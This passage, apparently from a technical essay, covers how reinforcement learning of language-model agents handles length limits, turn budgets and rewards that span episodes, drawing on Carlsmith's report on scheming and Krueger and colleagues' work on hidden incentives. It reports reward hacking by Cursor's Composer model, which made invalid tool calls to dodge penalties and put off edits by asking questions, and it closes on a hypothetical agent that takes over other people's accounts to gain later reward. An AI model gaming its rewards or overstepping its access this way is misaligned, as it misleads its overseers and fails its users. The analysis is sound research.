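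A designer who has value estimates need not bootstrap from them at the length limit. *ShiQ* (2025) learns such estimates for language models but sets the discount factor to zero at both the stop token and the maximum length. In White's notation, this makes the length limit a real end of the task.

### Scoring a response that runs out of room

The simplest choice is to score a truncated response as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started with this rule, giving 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. *DAPO* reports that the rule disrupted training because it could penalize sound reasoning just for being long.

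They tried two alternatives. Overlong filtering leaves truncated responses out of the update, and soft overlong punishment subtracts a growing amount from the reward as a response approaches the limit. The limit was 20,480 tokens, and the penalty began at 16,384.

| Length of response | Penalty | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
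| 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Cut off at the limit | −1 | – | −2 |

The developers trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. Basic GRPO scored 30%. Filtering raised this to 36%, and the soft punishment later raised it from 38% to 41%. They added the techniques one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order.

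*VL Norm* (2025) tested a smaller model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found no benefit from either technique. Filtering produced the longest responses, while the soft punishment produced the shortest, which limited how much the model explored.

Filtering out truncated responses can make responses longer under GRPO. Leaving a response out of the update has the same direct effect as giving it an advantage of zero, which is what a response with exactly average reward gets. If a quarter of the group's answers are right, a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, so a model whose answer has less than a 25% chance of being right has a higher expected advantage if it keeps writing until the software cuts it off. Filtering therefore protects both sound reasoning that needs more room and endless repetition.

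Hou and colleagues use the failure score deliberately to shorten answers. They start with a model that already writes long answers, tell it the limit in the prompt, and give a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct and within that limit. They train in three stages with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
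|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The first model had not been through reinforcement learning before, so training on mathematics may have offset some of the harm from the limit. The other two had, and their scores fell by 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points. Lowering the limit in stages helped DeepScaleR but not QwQ-32B. DeepScaleR scored only 61.7% when Hou and colleagues imposed the 2,000-token limit all at once.

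A designer can also let the user set the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each question, with a target $n^*$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their method, LCPO (length controlled policy optimisation), uses the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003 \times |n^* - n|$$

where $n$ is the actual length and $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens gets 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length gets 0. The penalty applies in both directions, so the model loses reward if it finishes early.

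They then trained a second version to treat the target as a maximum. Its reward is zero for wrong answers, and for correct ones it is

$$r = \text{clip}\bigl(\alpha\,(n^* - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\bigr)$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.0003$, a correct answer gets 0.5 at the target length, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. The gradual slope gives GRPO a difference to learn from even when every answer in a group is correct but too long.

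Average lengths came within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems but were off by 20 to 40% on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The second version was about as accurate as the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no length targets. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model whose developers adopted both rewards, with targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

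An agent that uses tools may have no answer when its run is truncated. *AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search large images by zooming in on one region after another. It compares two earlier systems. DeepEyes scores a run that exceeds its turn limit as wrong, and Mini-o3 leaves such runs out of the update. The paper argues that the first approach discourages long searches and the second teaches the agent nothing about what to do when its turns run out.

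In AdaTurn, the agent knows how many turns it has. If it requests another tool on its last turn, the software discards the request and sends a message saying that the budget is used up and that the agent should give its best final answer. That answer is scored like any other. The limit is therefore part of the task, and the agent practises deciding what to answer when it runs out of turns.

| VisualProbe test set | Mini-o3, 4 turns | AdaTurn, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns | AdaTurn, 32 turns |
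|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 26.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% | 48.1% |
| Medium | 36.7% | 47.6% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Easy | 42.4% | 61.2% | 67.0% | 66.7% |

Some of the gain at four turns may come from asking for an answer, since even a guess is better than no answer. But the agent did worse when Liang and colleagues trained only the forced final answer and not the search before it, which suggests that it also has to learn to search differently when it has few turns.

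### How averaging over tokens lengthens wrong answers

GRPO can lengthen wrong answers even though the reward does not favour length. The cause is a division in the update rule. Leaving out some details that limit the size of each change, GRPO changes the model in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t})$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$, and $\nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t})$ is the direction that makes its token $t$ more likely. Each token's weight is the advantage divided by the length of the answer.

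| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty, so training suppresses long wrong answers less than short ones. It also favours short right answers over long ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It removes the division by length, so every token is weighted by the full advantage. This matches the standard objective, because a trajectory's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and the expected return does not divide that sum by length.

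Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. If one of sixteen answers to a question is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, while if eight are right it is 0.5. Dividing by it therefore gives the first question about twice as much weight per unit of reward as the second.

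When DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero, the responses grew steadily longer, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from this bias in the update rule. They found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, some of them older than GRPO.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this explanation by comparing two simpler training methods. Training on both right and wrong answers led to longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

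The effect can be small at first. *R$^2$PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average right answer stayed at 212.

Removing the bias does not always improve accuracy. *VL Norm* compared three ways of weighting tokens, using two sizes of model on Countdown and mathematics. GRPO's division by length had the highest average score, 0.680, and Dr. GRPO's rule had the lowest, 0.662. *DAPO*'s rule, which weights every token equally by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, scored 0.672. One possible reason is that dividing by length reduces the large random variation that long responses add to the update. Dr. GRPO's rule fits the goal of maximising expected return more closely, but with a limited number of samples, a model can still learn more from a biased update.

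### Giving tokens a cost

Dr. GRPO stops the update rule from favouring long wrong answers over short ones, but correct answers still earn the same return whatever their length. To give shorter correct answers a higher return, the designer has to penalize each token.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* discounts the final reward for each token of reasoning. It compares reasoning to a shortest-path problem, in which the model should reach the correct answer in as few steps as possible. In its experiments, discounting shortened the reasoning while preserving accuracy.

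Suppose a model can reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 10,000 tokens and be right 95% of the time. The discount factor has to be extremely close to 1 for the longer reasoning to have the higher expected return.

| Discount factor per token | Value of short reasoning | Value of long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 0.99999 | 0.891 | 0.860 |
| 0.999999 | 0.899 | 0.941 |
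| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The long reasoning has the higher value only if the discount factor is above about 0.999994. Above that threshold, the more accurate policy has the higher value, and discounting only decides between equally accurate policies. This is again Blackwell optimality, which the paper uses to analyse the method.

Another option is to subtract a fixed amount for each token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the model may then stop early instead of solving the problem. Suppose a hard question takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for a 30% chance of success. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, trying has an expected return of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it is better to stop at once. With a discount factor of 0.9999 instead of the penalty, the expected return is 0.3 × 0.61 = 0.18, so trying is still better than stopping. If the reward is zero or more, discounting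 it can never make an attempt worse than giving up.

Discounting also has a drawback, because it gives little credit to early steps whose benefits come much later. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that with a lower discount factor on the correctness reward, the model switched between approaches more often and dropped any that did not seem to lead to an answer immediately.

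### Agents that know their budget

An agent with a limited number of turns needs the number remaining as an input, for the same reason a simulated robot with a real deadline needs a clock. Two studies from late 2026 gave agents this number during training.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, first tested agents trained with a generous fixed turn limit. The tasks were a grid game called FrozenLake, programming, calling software functions and querying a database. The researchers told the agents their total and remaining turns, and counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The trained agents beat the original model when they had all the turns, but this advantage mostly disappeared or reversed when they had only a quarter of them.

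They then examined single decisions. In programming, the trained agent chose a better action than the original model in only 46.8% of situations, but in 67.3% of situations immediately after a deliberately inserted error. In FrozenLake, the figures were 42.8% and 65.7%. Training had mainly taught the agents to recover from mistakes, as one would expect when the reward doesn't penalize mistakes that are later corrected. Recovery takes extra turns, which an agent with a tight turn limit doesn't have.

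Their remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the reward but varies the turn limit. For each group of attempts, it draws a limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns, and a run that doesn't finish within that limit gets a reward of zero. The table gives success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters trained with GRPO.

| Task | Turns allowed | Original model | Fixed limit | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
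| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| | 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Programming | 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| | 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Function calls | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| | 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Database queries | 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| | 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix added an average of 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns and about 1 point with all of them.

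In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) asked which reward works best for an agent with a stated budget. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps, and in a grid game called BabyAI. The budget limited the agent's turns, tokens or calls to the apps, and after every turn the software reported how much was left. They used Dr. GRPO, partly to keep failed runs from growing longer, and did not discount rewards.

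Stating the budget was not enough to keep the agents within it. With 36 steps allowed in AppWorld, the original 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within budget. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents still often exceeded the budget.

The next table compares six ways of scoring a run that exceeds its budget. The gap is how many percentage points a method's success rate falls below the best method's at each budget, averaged across budgets, so lower is better.

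| What happens to an over-budget run | Average gap |
|---|---|
| The software stops it at the limit | 7.56 |
| It continues but scores 0 | 3.33 |
| It continues but scores −1 | 6.00 |
| It continues and loses reward in proportion to the excess, as in *DAPO* | 14.01 |
| It continues and loses reward along an S-shaped curve | 3.82 |
| It continues and pays a penalty for overspending, adjusted during training, plus one for the excess | 2.92 |

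In both of the first two rows, the agent gains nothing from a success after the limit, but letting the run continue more than halved the gap. Lamb and colleagues point out that training can then also discourage the actions the agent took after the limit, which are missing from the training data if the software stops the run. They trained each method with only one random seed per setting, so small differences in the table mean little.

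Agents trained with these rewards made around 1.9 app calls per step when they had a budget of ten steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained on task success alone made about one call per step whatever the budget. The improvement carried over to budgets not used in training and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

Companies have used similar rewards to train larger models. According to Lamb and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot trained a separate version of its Kimi K3 model for each level of effort, with a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget, and then combined the versions into one.

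### Different limits in training and use

Developers often limit episodes more tightly during training than afterwards. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a programming agent with at most 60 turns and tested it with up to 150. They also doubled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Shorter runs reduced the computation needed for training, because each update needs several attempts at every task. In testing, the agent made only one attempt per task, and the extra turns gave it more opportunity to read code, check its work and submit it.

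| Study | Limit in training | Highest limit in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | About 4,000 tokens | About 8,000 tokens |
| Liang and colleagues | 4 to 12 turns | 32 turns |
| Tang and colleagues | 60 turns, 65,536 tokens | 150 turns, 131,072 tokens |

In these cases, the training limit is at least partly a convenience. But a language model trained without a value function cannot bootstrap at the limit, so it gets no credit for a promising run that the software cuts off. If repairing a program takes 80 turns, an agent with a 60-turn limit never receives a reward for completing the repair, and it can learn the skill only indirectly, from shorter repairs.

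Such indirect learning does happen. After the last stage of training with a 2,000-token limit, Hou and colleagues' smallest model still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME problems. No answer that long could have earned a reward in that stage. The model had evidently learned to shorten its reasoning without learning that 2,000 tokens was the limit. Liang and colleagues' agent also kept improving when given more turns than it had in training.

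Tang and colleagues exclude truncated runs from their count of runs usable for training. Their software also reminds the agent to save some steps for checking and submitting the repair, so that it does not reach the limit with nothing to submit.

An agent that knows its limit may also stop too early. Suppose it has a draft answer with a 40% chance of being right. Further checking would raise this to 70%, but half the time the check would not finish before the limit. If an unfinished run scores zero, checking has an expected return of 0.35, compared with 0.4 for submitting the draft, so the agent should submit. If the run can continue past the limit, the agent should check.

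A harsh penalty for exceeding the budget gives an agent more reason to stop. If an over-budget run scores −1, submitting a wrong answer within budget is better than finishing the task late, but if it scores 0, the two are equal, so an agent that is about to fail loses nothing by trying for longer. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, agents that scored −1 for overspending were generally the most likely to stay within budget, but they completed fewer tasks within it than agents that scored 0. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes agents hesitant near the limit.

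Similarly, a full context window may or may not end the task. If the software stops the agent when the window fills, the agent should save room for a final answer. But if the software summarises the work so far and lets the agent continue from the summary, an agent that hurries to finish wastes the time it has left. To train an agent for such runs, the designer would have to treat the whole task as one episode, continuing across the summaries, and give the reward at the end. If each window were a separate episode with its own score, the agent would receive no credit for writing a summary that helped it succeed later.

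## Whether training rewards effects on later episodes

Like a summary for the next context window, a chatbot's answer can have effects that outlast an episode. For example, it may change what the user asks the next day. Standard theory excludes such effects by assuming that each episode starts independently of how the last one ended. If that assumption fails, training might push an agent to give up reward in the current episode to get more in later ones.

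### What a policy gradient credits

PPO, GRPO and many other algorithms are policy-gradient methods. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, these methods change $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\, G_t\right]$$

As in GRPO's update rule, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the direction that makes action $A_t$ more likely. The formula multiplies it by the return $G_t$, which includes rewards only up to the end of the episode, so any effect $A_t$ has on the next episode's rewards does not change its weight.

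An action in one episode can affect the next episode's starting state, but updates from that next episode adjust only the actions the agent takes during it. The formula treats the starting-state probability $\Pr(S_0)$ as fixed, even if the agent's earlier behaviour helped determine it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Each day is an episode, and the agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If the same policy acts every day and gives with probability $p$, its average reward per day is $10p + (1-p) = 1 + 9p$, so always giving is best in the long run. But giving lowers the agent's reward for that day by 1, so a policy gradient computed from each day's reward trains it to take.

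Carlsmith wonders whether training might favor giving anyway. An agent that starts the day with a gift gets more reward than expected, so training might reinforce whatever policy led to the gift. We can check this for an agent that gives half the time and therefore expects a reward of 5.5 per day. The table shows how far each reward is above or below 5.5.

| Today's action | Gift from yesterday | No gift | Average |
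|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 | 0 − 5.5 = −5.5 | −0.5 |
| Take | 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 | 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 | +0.5 |

A gift reinforces whatever the agent does that day, but it adds the same 10 to the score of either action. The policy picks today's action at random, regardless of whether a gift arrived, so the gift's effect cancels out and taking scores 1 more than giving on average. Chance can still favour giving for a while in a particular run.

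### Playing against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a similar case, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action. The agent's reward depends on that previous action, but the agent cannot observe it.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
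| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 1/2 but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so an agent averages 0 per round if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which makes each round a separate episode. They wanted to know which algorithms would then defect, ignoring the next round as a designer would expect.

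REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, almost always learned to defect. Q-learning, however, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, even though its discount factor was also zero. In such runs it kept cooperating around 80 to 90% of the time, and this persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

The cause is that Q-learning here estimates an action's value as the average reward the action has earned so far. The agent chooses the action with the higher estimate, except that it acts at random 10% of the time. While it is mostly cooperating, an occasional defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the agent defects several times in a row. Every defection after the first earns −1/2, so the estimate falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07.

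This balance depends on the agent's starting conditions. To produce it, Krueger and colleagues had to start the agent as if it had just cooperated and give it a made-up memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

The agent also never learns that cooperating is best. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues: when rewards depend on the policy itself, algorithms that learn action values cannot converge to a policy unless it is ratifiable, meaning that its actions still look best once the agent follows it. Steady cooperation isn't ratifiable. If the agent cooperates 95% of the time, defecting earns 0.45 on average and cooperating earns −0.05. Q-learning can therefore stay near cooperation but can't converge to it.

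### Selection in an outer loop

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. This selection acts as an outer loop around the ordinary updates, and it may respond to consequences that the updates ignore, such as effects on later episodes.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, and the ranking used only rewards from the last step before selection. Yet large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when selection was frequent.

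A longer time span partly explains the cooperation. If selection happens every ten steps, a learner that cooperated on the ninth step has a higher reward on the tenth. But cooperation also emerged when $T$ was 1, where each comparison covers a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that cooperation is then correlated with higher reward, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too and is receiving the benefit.

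They illustrate this with five cooperating learners, one of which switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so selection replaces a second learner with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 but the original earns −1/2. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to remove the defectors.

To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last $T$ steps.

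| Learner (discount factor of zero) | Outer loop | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | Almost always defects |
| Q-learning | None | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs, after a special start |
| REINFORCE | Population-based training | Often cooperates in large populations, even at $T = 1$ |
| REINFORCE | REINFORCE over $T$ steps | Cooperates only if $T$ is above 1 |

A longer time span can be enough on its own to produce cooperation, as the last row shows, and so can correlation, as Q-learning shows.

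The same thing happened in a prediction task without any explicit actions. A program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other lost its randomness on the next step. Ordinary training produced guesses near zero, while population-based training often produced programs whose guesses increased the immediate error but reduced later error.

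Carlsmith gives another example of an outer loop, in which developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the final game. If an agent can sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, selection favours doing so. A looser outer loop forms when researchers try many algorithms and keep the ones that work. Carlsmith expects most such loops to be much weaker than the updates. The prisoner's dilemma results are consistent with this, since population-based training needed large populations to have a strong effect. Krueger and colleagues used up to 1,000 learners, each with a single adjustable number, but few developers could afford to train even a hundred copies of a large language model.

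### Changing the readers instead of the predictions

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, and the site showed the predicted article at the top. Each time a user saw a top article, that type of user became more interested in that type of article. Users also became more likely to return if the top article interested them.

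The network can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making users more predictable. Its ordinary updates reward only accuracy on the current user. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 networks in each trial and selecting every ten steps.

With selection, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site. A network that learns faster might change its users more because it makes better recommendations, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks with the same accuracy. Selection led to larger changes above 60% accuracy but smaller ones at low accuracy.

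The experiment shows that an outer loop can increase a program's influence on its users without any change to the score it learns from. It can't show how much real recommendations change people, because the designers built that influence into the simulation. These results also appeared only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which means running several copies of the environment and moving every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next instead of itself, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, although populations of ten with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run mostly cooperated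 once context swapping was used.

Context swapping did not work on the news site. Readers came to differ between copies of the site, so a network adapted to one copy could be poorly suited to the next. Swapping had little effect on how much readers changed under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no selection.

### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

Carlsmith uses these results to distinguish two meanings of the word "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural unit that a designer has chosen, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot, usually with a reward at the end. An incentivized episode is the period whose consequences training directly pressures a model to optimize. In the gift example, the intuitive episode is a day. The incentivized episode is also a day under a policy gradient, but longer if an outer loop favours agents that give.

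The incentivized episode can't extend past the end of training. If training ends in July, no update can depend on something that happens in August. The episode may be far shorter than the full training run, and Carlsmith thinks it often is, perhaps even by default, but a designer has to look closely at the algorithm and run experiments to find out. For example, someone training a language model on text might mistakenly treat the prediction of each word as a separate episode. The network reuses its calculations for one word when it predicts later ones, so training also rewards calculations that help with those later words.

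Carlsmith acknowledges that the definition is imprecise. It covers only consequences that occur and then affect an update. Suppose a supervisor predicts how many gold coins an action will eventually produce and immediately rewards the model based on that prediction. If the predictions were perfect, the updates would be the same as if the supervisor had waited for the coins, but Carlsmith does not count the later coins as part of the incentivized episode. A company could also reward a model today for decisions that seem likely to increase the company's profit over many years. Pursuing long-term profit might then earn the most reward, even though no update depends on the later profits.

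A commenter on the website LessWrong, where Carlsmith published this part of the report, objected that the concept is confused. The commenter argued that the definition assumes training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about anything beyond the episode, when only consequences after the end of training are excluded by definition. Suppose developers could read a model's goals from its internal activity and rewarded any sign that it cared about next year. Every reward would arrive within the episode, but training would push the model to care about what happens long after it. The commenter suggested the name "incentivizing episode", because we know which events cause the updates but not everything those updates encourage.

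The objection is right about the definition, though Carlsmith had already allowed for similar cases, such as the company that rewards good long-term decisions. It doesn't affect the policy-gradient argument, because the formula still determines which consequences can enter an update, and tomorrow's 10 in the gifts example never enters one. But we can't tell from the formula which habits or goals will earn the most reward within an episode, and some of those may concern the distant future.

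### Summing reward across episodes on purpose

Some designers want an agent to give up reward in one episode to earn more in the next. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks to learn how to adapt quickly to a new one. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) group several episodes of the same task into a trial and maximise the total reward over the trial. The environment resets after each episode, but the agent's memory carries over until the trial ends.

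Duan and colleagues tested this in randomly generated mazes with a hidden target. The maze and the target stayed the same for two episodes, so the best strategy was to explore efficiently in the first and go straight to the target in the second. In small mazes, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. When they allowed five episodes, the paths became slightly longer again, reaching 43.9 steps in the last. The agent had trained with only two episodes per maze, and it did not always retain the target's location.

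Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, apply the idea to language models with a method called LaMer. An agent gets up to three attempts at a task and writes a reflection after each failure, which it can read on the next attempt. The return for an action in attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

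where $N$ is the maximum number of attempts, $g_t^{(n)}$ is the ordinary return within the attempt and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt $m$. The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much later attempts count. At zero, the second term disappears and each attempt is an ordinary episode.

Suppose an agent has two attempts and stops once it succeeds. A familiar method works 30% of the time. Alternatively, the agent can explore on its first attempt, with no chance of success, and succeed 80% of the time on its second.

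| $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ | Familiar method twice | Explore, then act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.38 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.43 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |

Exploring is better only if the discount factor is above about 0.51. Jiang and colleagues used 0.6 by default, which worked best for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated shop Webshop. A discount factor of 0.9 was better for MineSweeper, where an agent has to uncover information about hidden mines.

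The next table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest tested method that trains on single episodes. Both used the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same number of attempts per update.

| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
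| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On two of the three tasks, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better over three attempts, as one would expect from an agent that uses its first attempt partly to gather information. A user who will make only one attempt would therefore get worse results with LaMer on those two tasks. Training also took about twice as long, because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

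Adding up reward over several episodes does not guarantee that an agent will explore. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) warns that the agent may still settle on whatever earns reward immediately. It describes a variant that rewards only the final episode, so the agent loses no reward by exploring in the earlier ones. *MAGE* (2026) instead rewards each episode's improvement over the one before. Without discounting, the sum of these improvements reduces to the last episode's score, because the earlier scores cancel.

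An agent can also carry lessons from one task to a different one. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) arranges related tasks in sequences of three, from easy to hard. After each task except the last, the agent rewrites a document of useful skills, and it carries only this document to the next task. The reward for solving a task depends only on that task, while the reward for writing the document is the discounted sum of the rewards from later tasks. With a discount factor of 0.6, an agent that fails the second task and solves the third receives 0.6 × 0 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.36 for the document it wrote after the first.

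The same model therefore has a different incentivized episode for each kind of work. Training rewards it for how the document it writes affects later tasks, but it gains no reward from taking a risk while solving one task just to learn something for the next.

SkillRise solved 84.4% of Webshop tasks on the first attempt, compared with 77.3% for GiGPO, and 54.6% of simulated science experiments, compared with 46.1%. On household tasks, its success rate rose from 83.6% in sequences of two to 87.5% in sequences of six. That is only five more tasks out of 128, so it is weaker evidence that the document keeps improving. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) uses a stricter rule, rewarding an agent for creating a skill only if the agent solved the original task and a later task both used the skill and succeeded.

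### Training on live users

When a company trains a model on conversations with real users, the episodes are connected even if the designer didn't plan it. The model's answers affect the users' work and habits, which then affect the inputs it receives next.

Performative reinforcement learning covers environments that change in response to the policy in use. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing methods retrain repeatedly, treating the environment as fixed each time. They aim for a performatively stable policy, which is the best response to the environment it produces. A performatively optimal policy earns the most reward once its effect on the environment is included. In Carlsmith's example, always taking is stable and earns 1 per day, while always giving is optimal and earns 10.

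Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains some of its models this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company updates its programming model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. A new version can reach users about every five hours. For an earlier model, Tab, which suggests edits as the user types, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next update.

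The Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The most likely reason is that the suggestions were better. But as with clicks on the simulated news site, the acceptance rate could also rise because users have changed how they work.

Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which Composer exploited its rewards. In one, the model took advantage of the fact that they had discarded any interaction containing an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. The same weakness arises when developers leave truncated responses out of an update.

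Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses that included edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward.

Both tricks earned reward within a single interaction, so neither is evidence that Composer learned to influence users to gain later rewards. An ordinary policy gradient would give Composer no credit for such influence unless the reward for one interaction included what happened in later ones. The company's choice among versions is a possible outer loop, since the company compares versions on measures such as how often an edit stays in the user's code. Users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours before a user judges the complete result, so each reward would also reflect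 consequences over a longer period.

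## Whether short episodes make an agent safer

If each reward reflects several hours of an agent's work, as Cursor expects for its future models, training can favour plans that take hours to produce results. Some safety researchers want to keep the rewarded period short instead. Suppose an agent could spend part of a ten-minute episode gaining access to other people's accounts, which would lower that episode's return by 1 but bring the agent 100 in reward next week. An agent that maximises only the current episode's reward would reject this plan, even though it would add 99 over a month of episodes.

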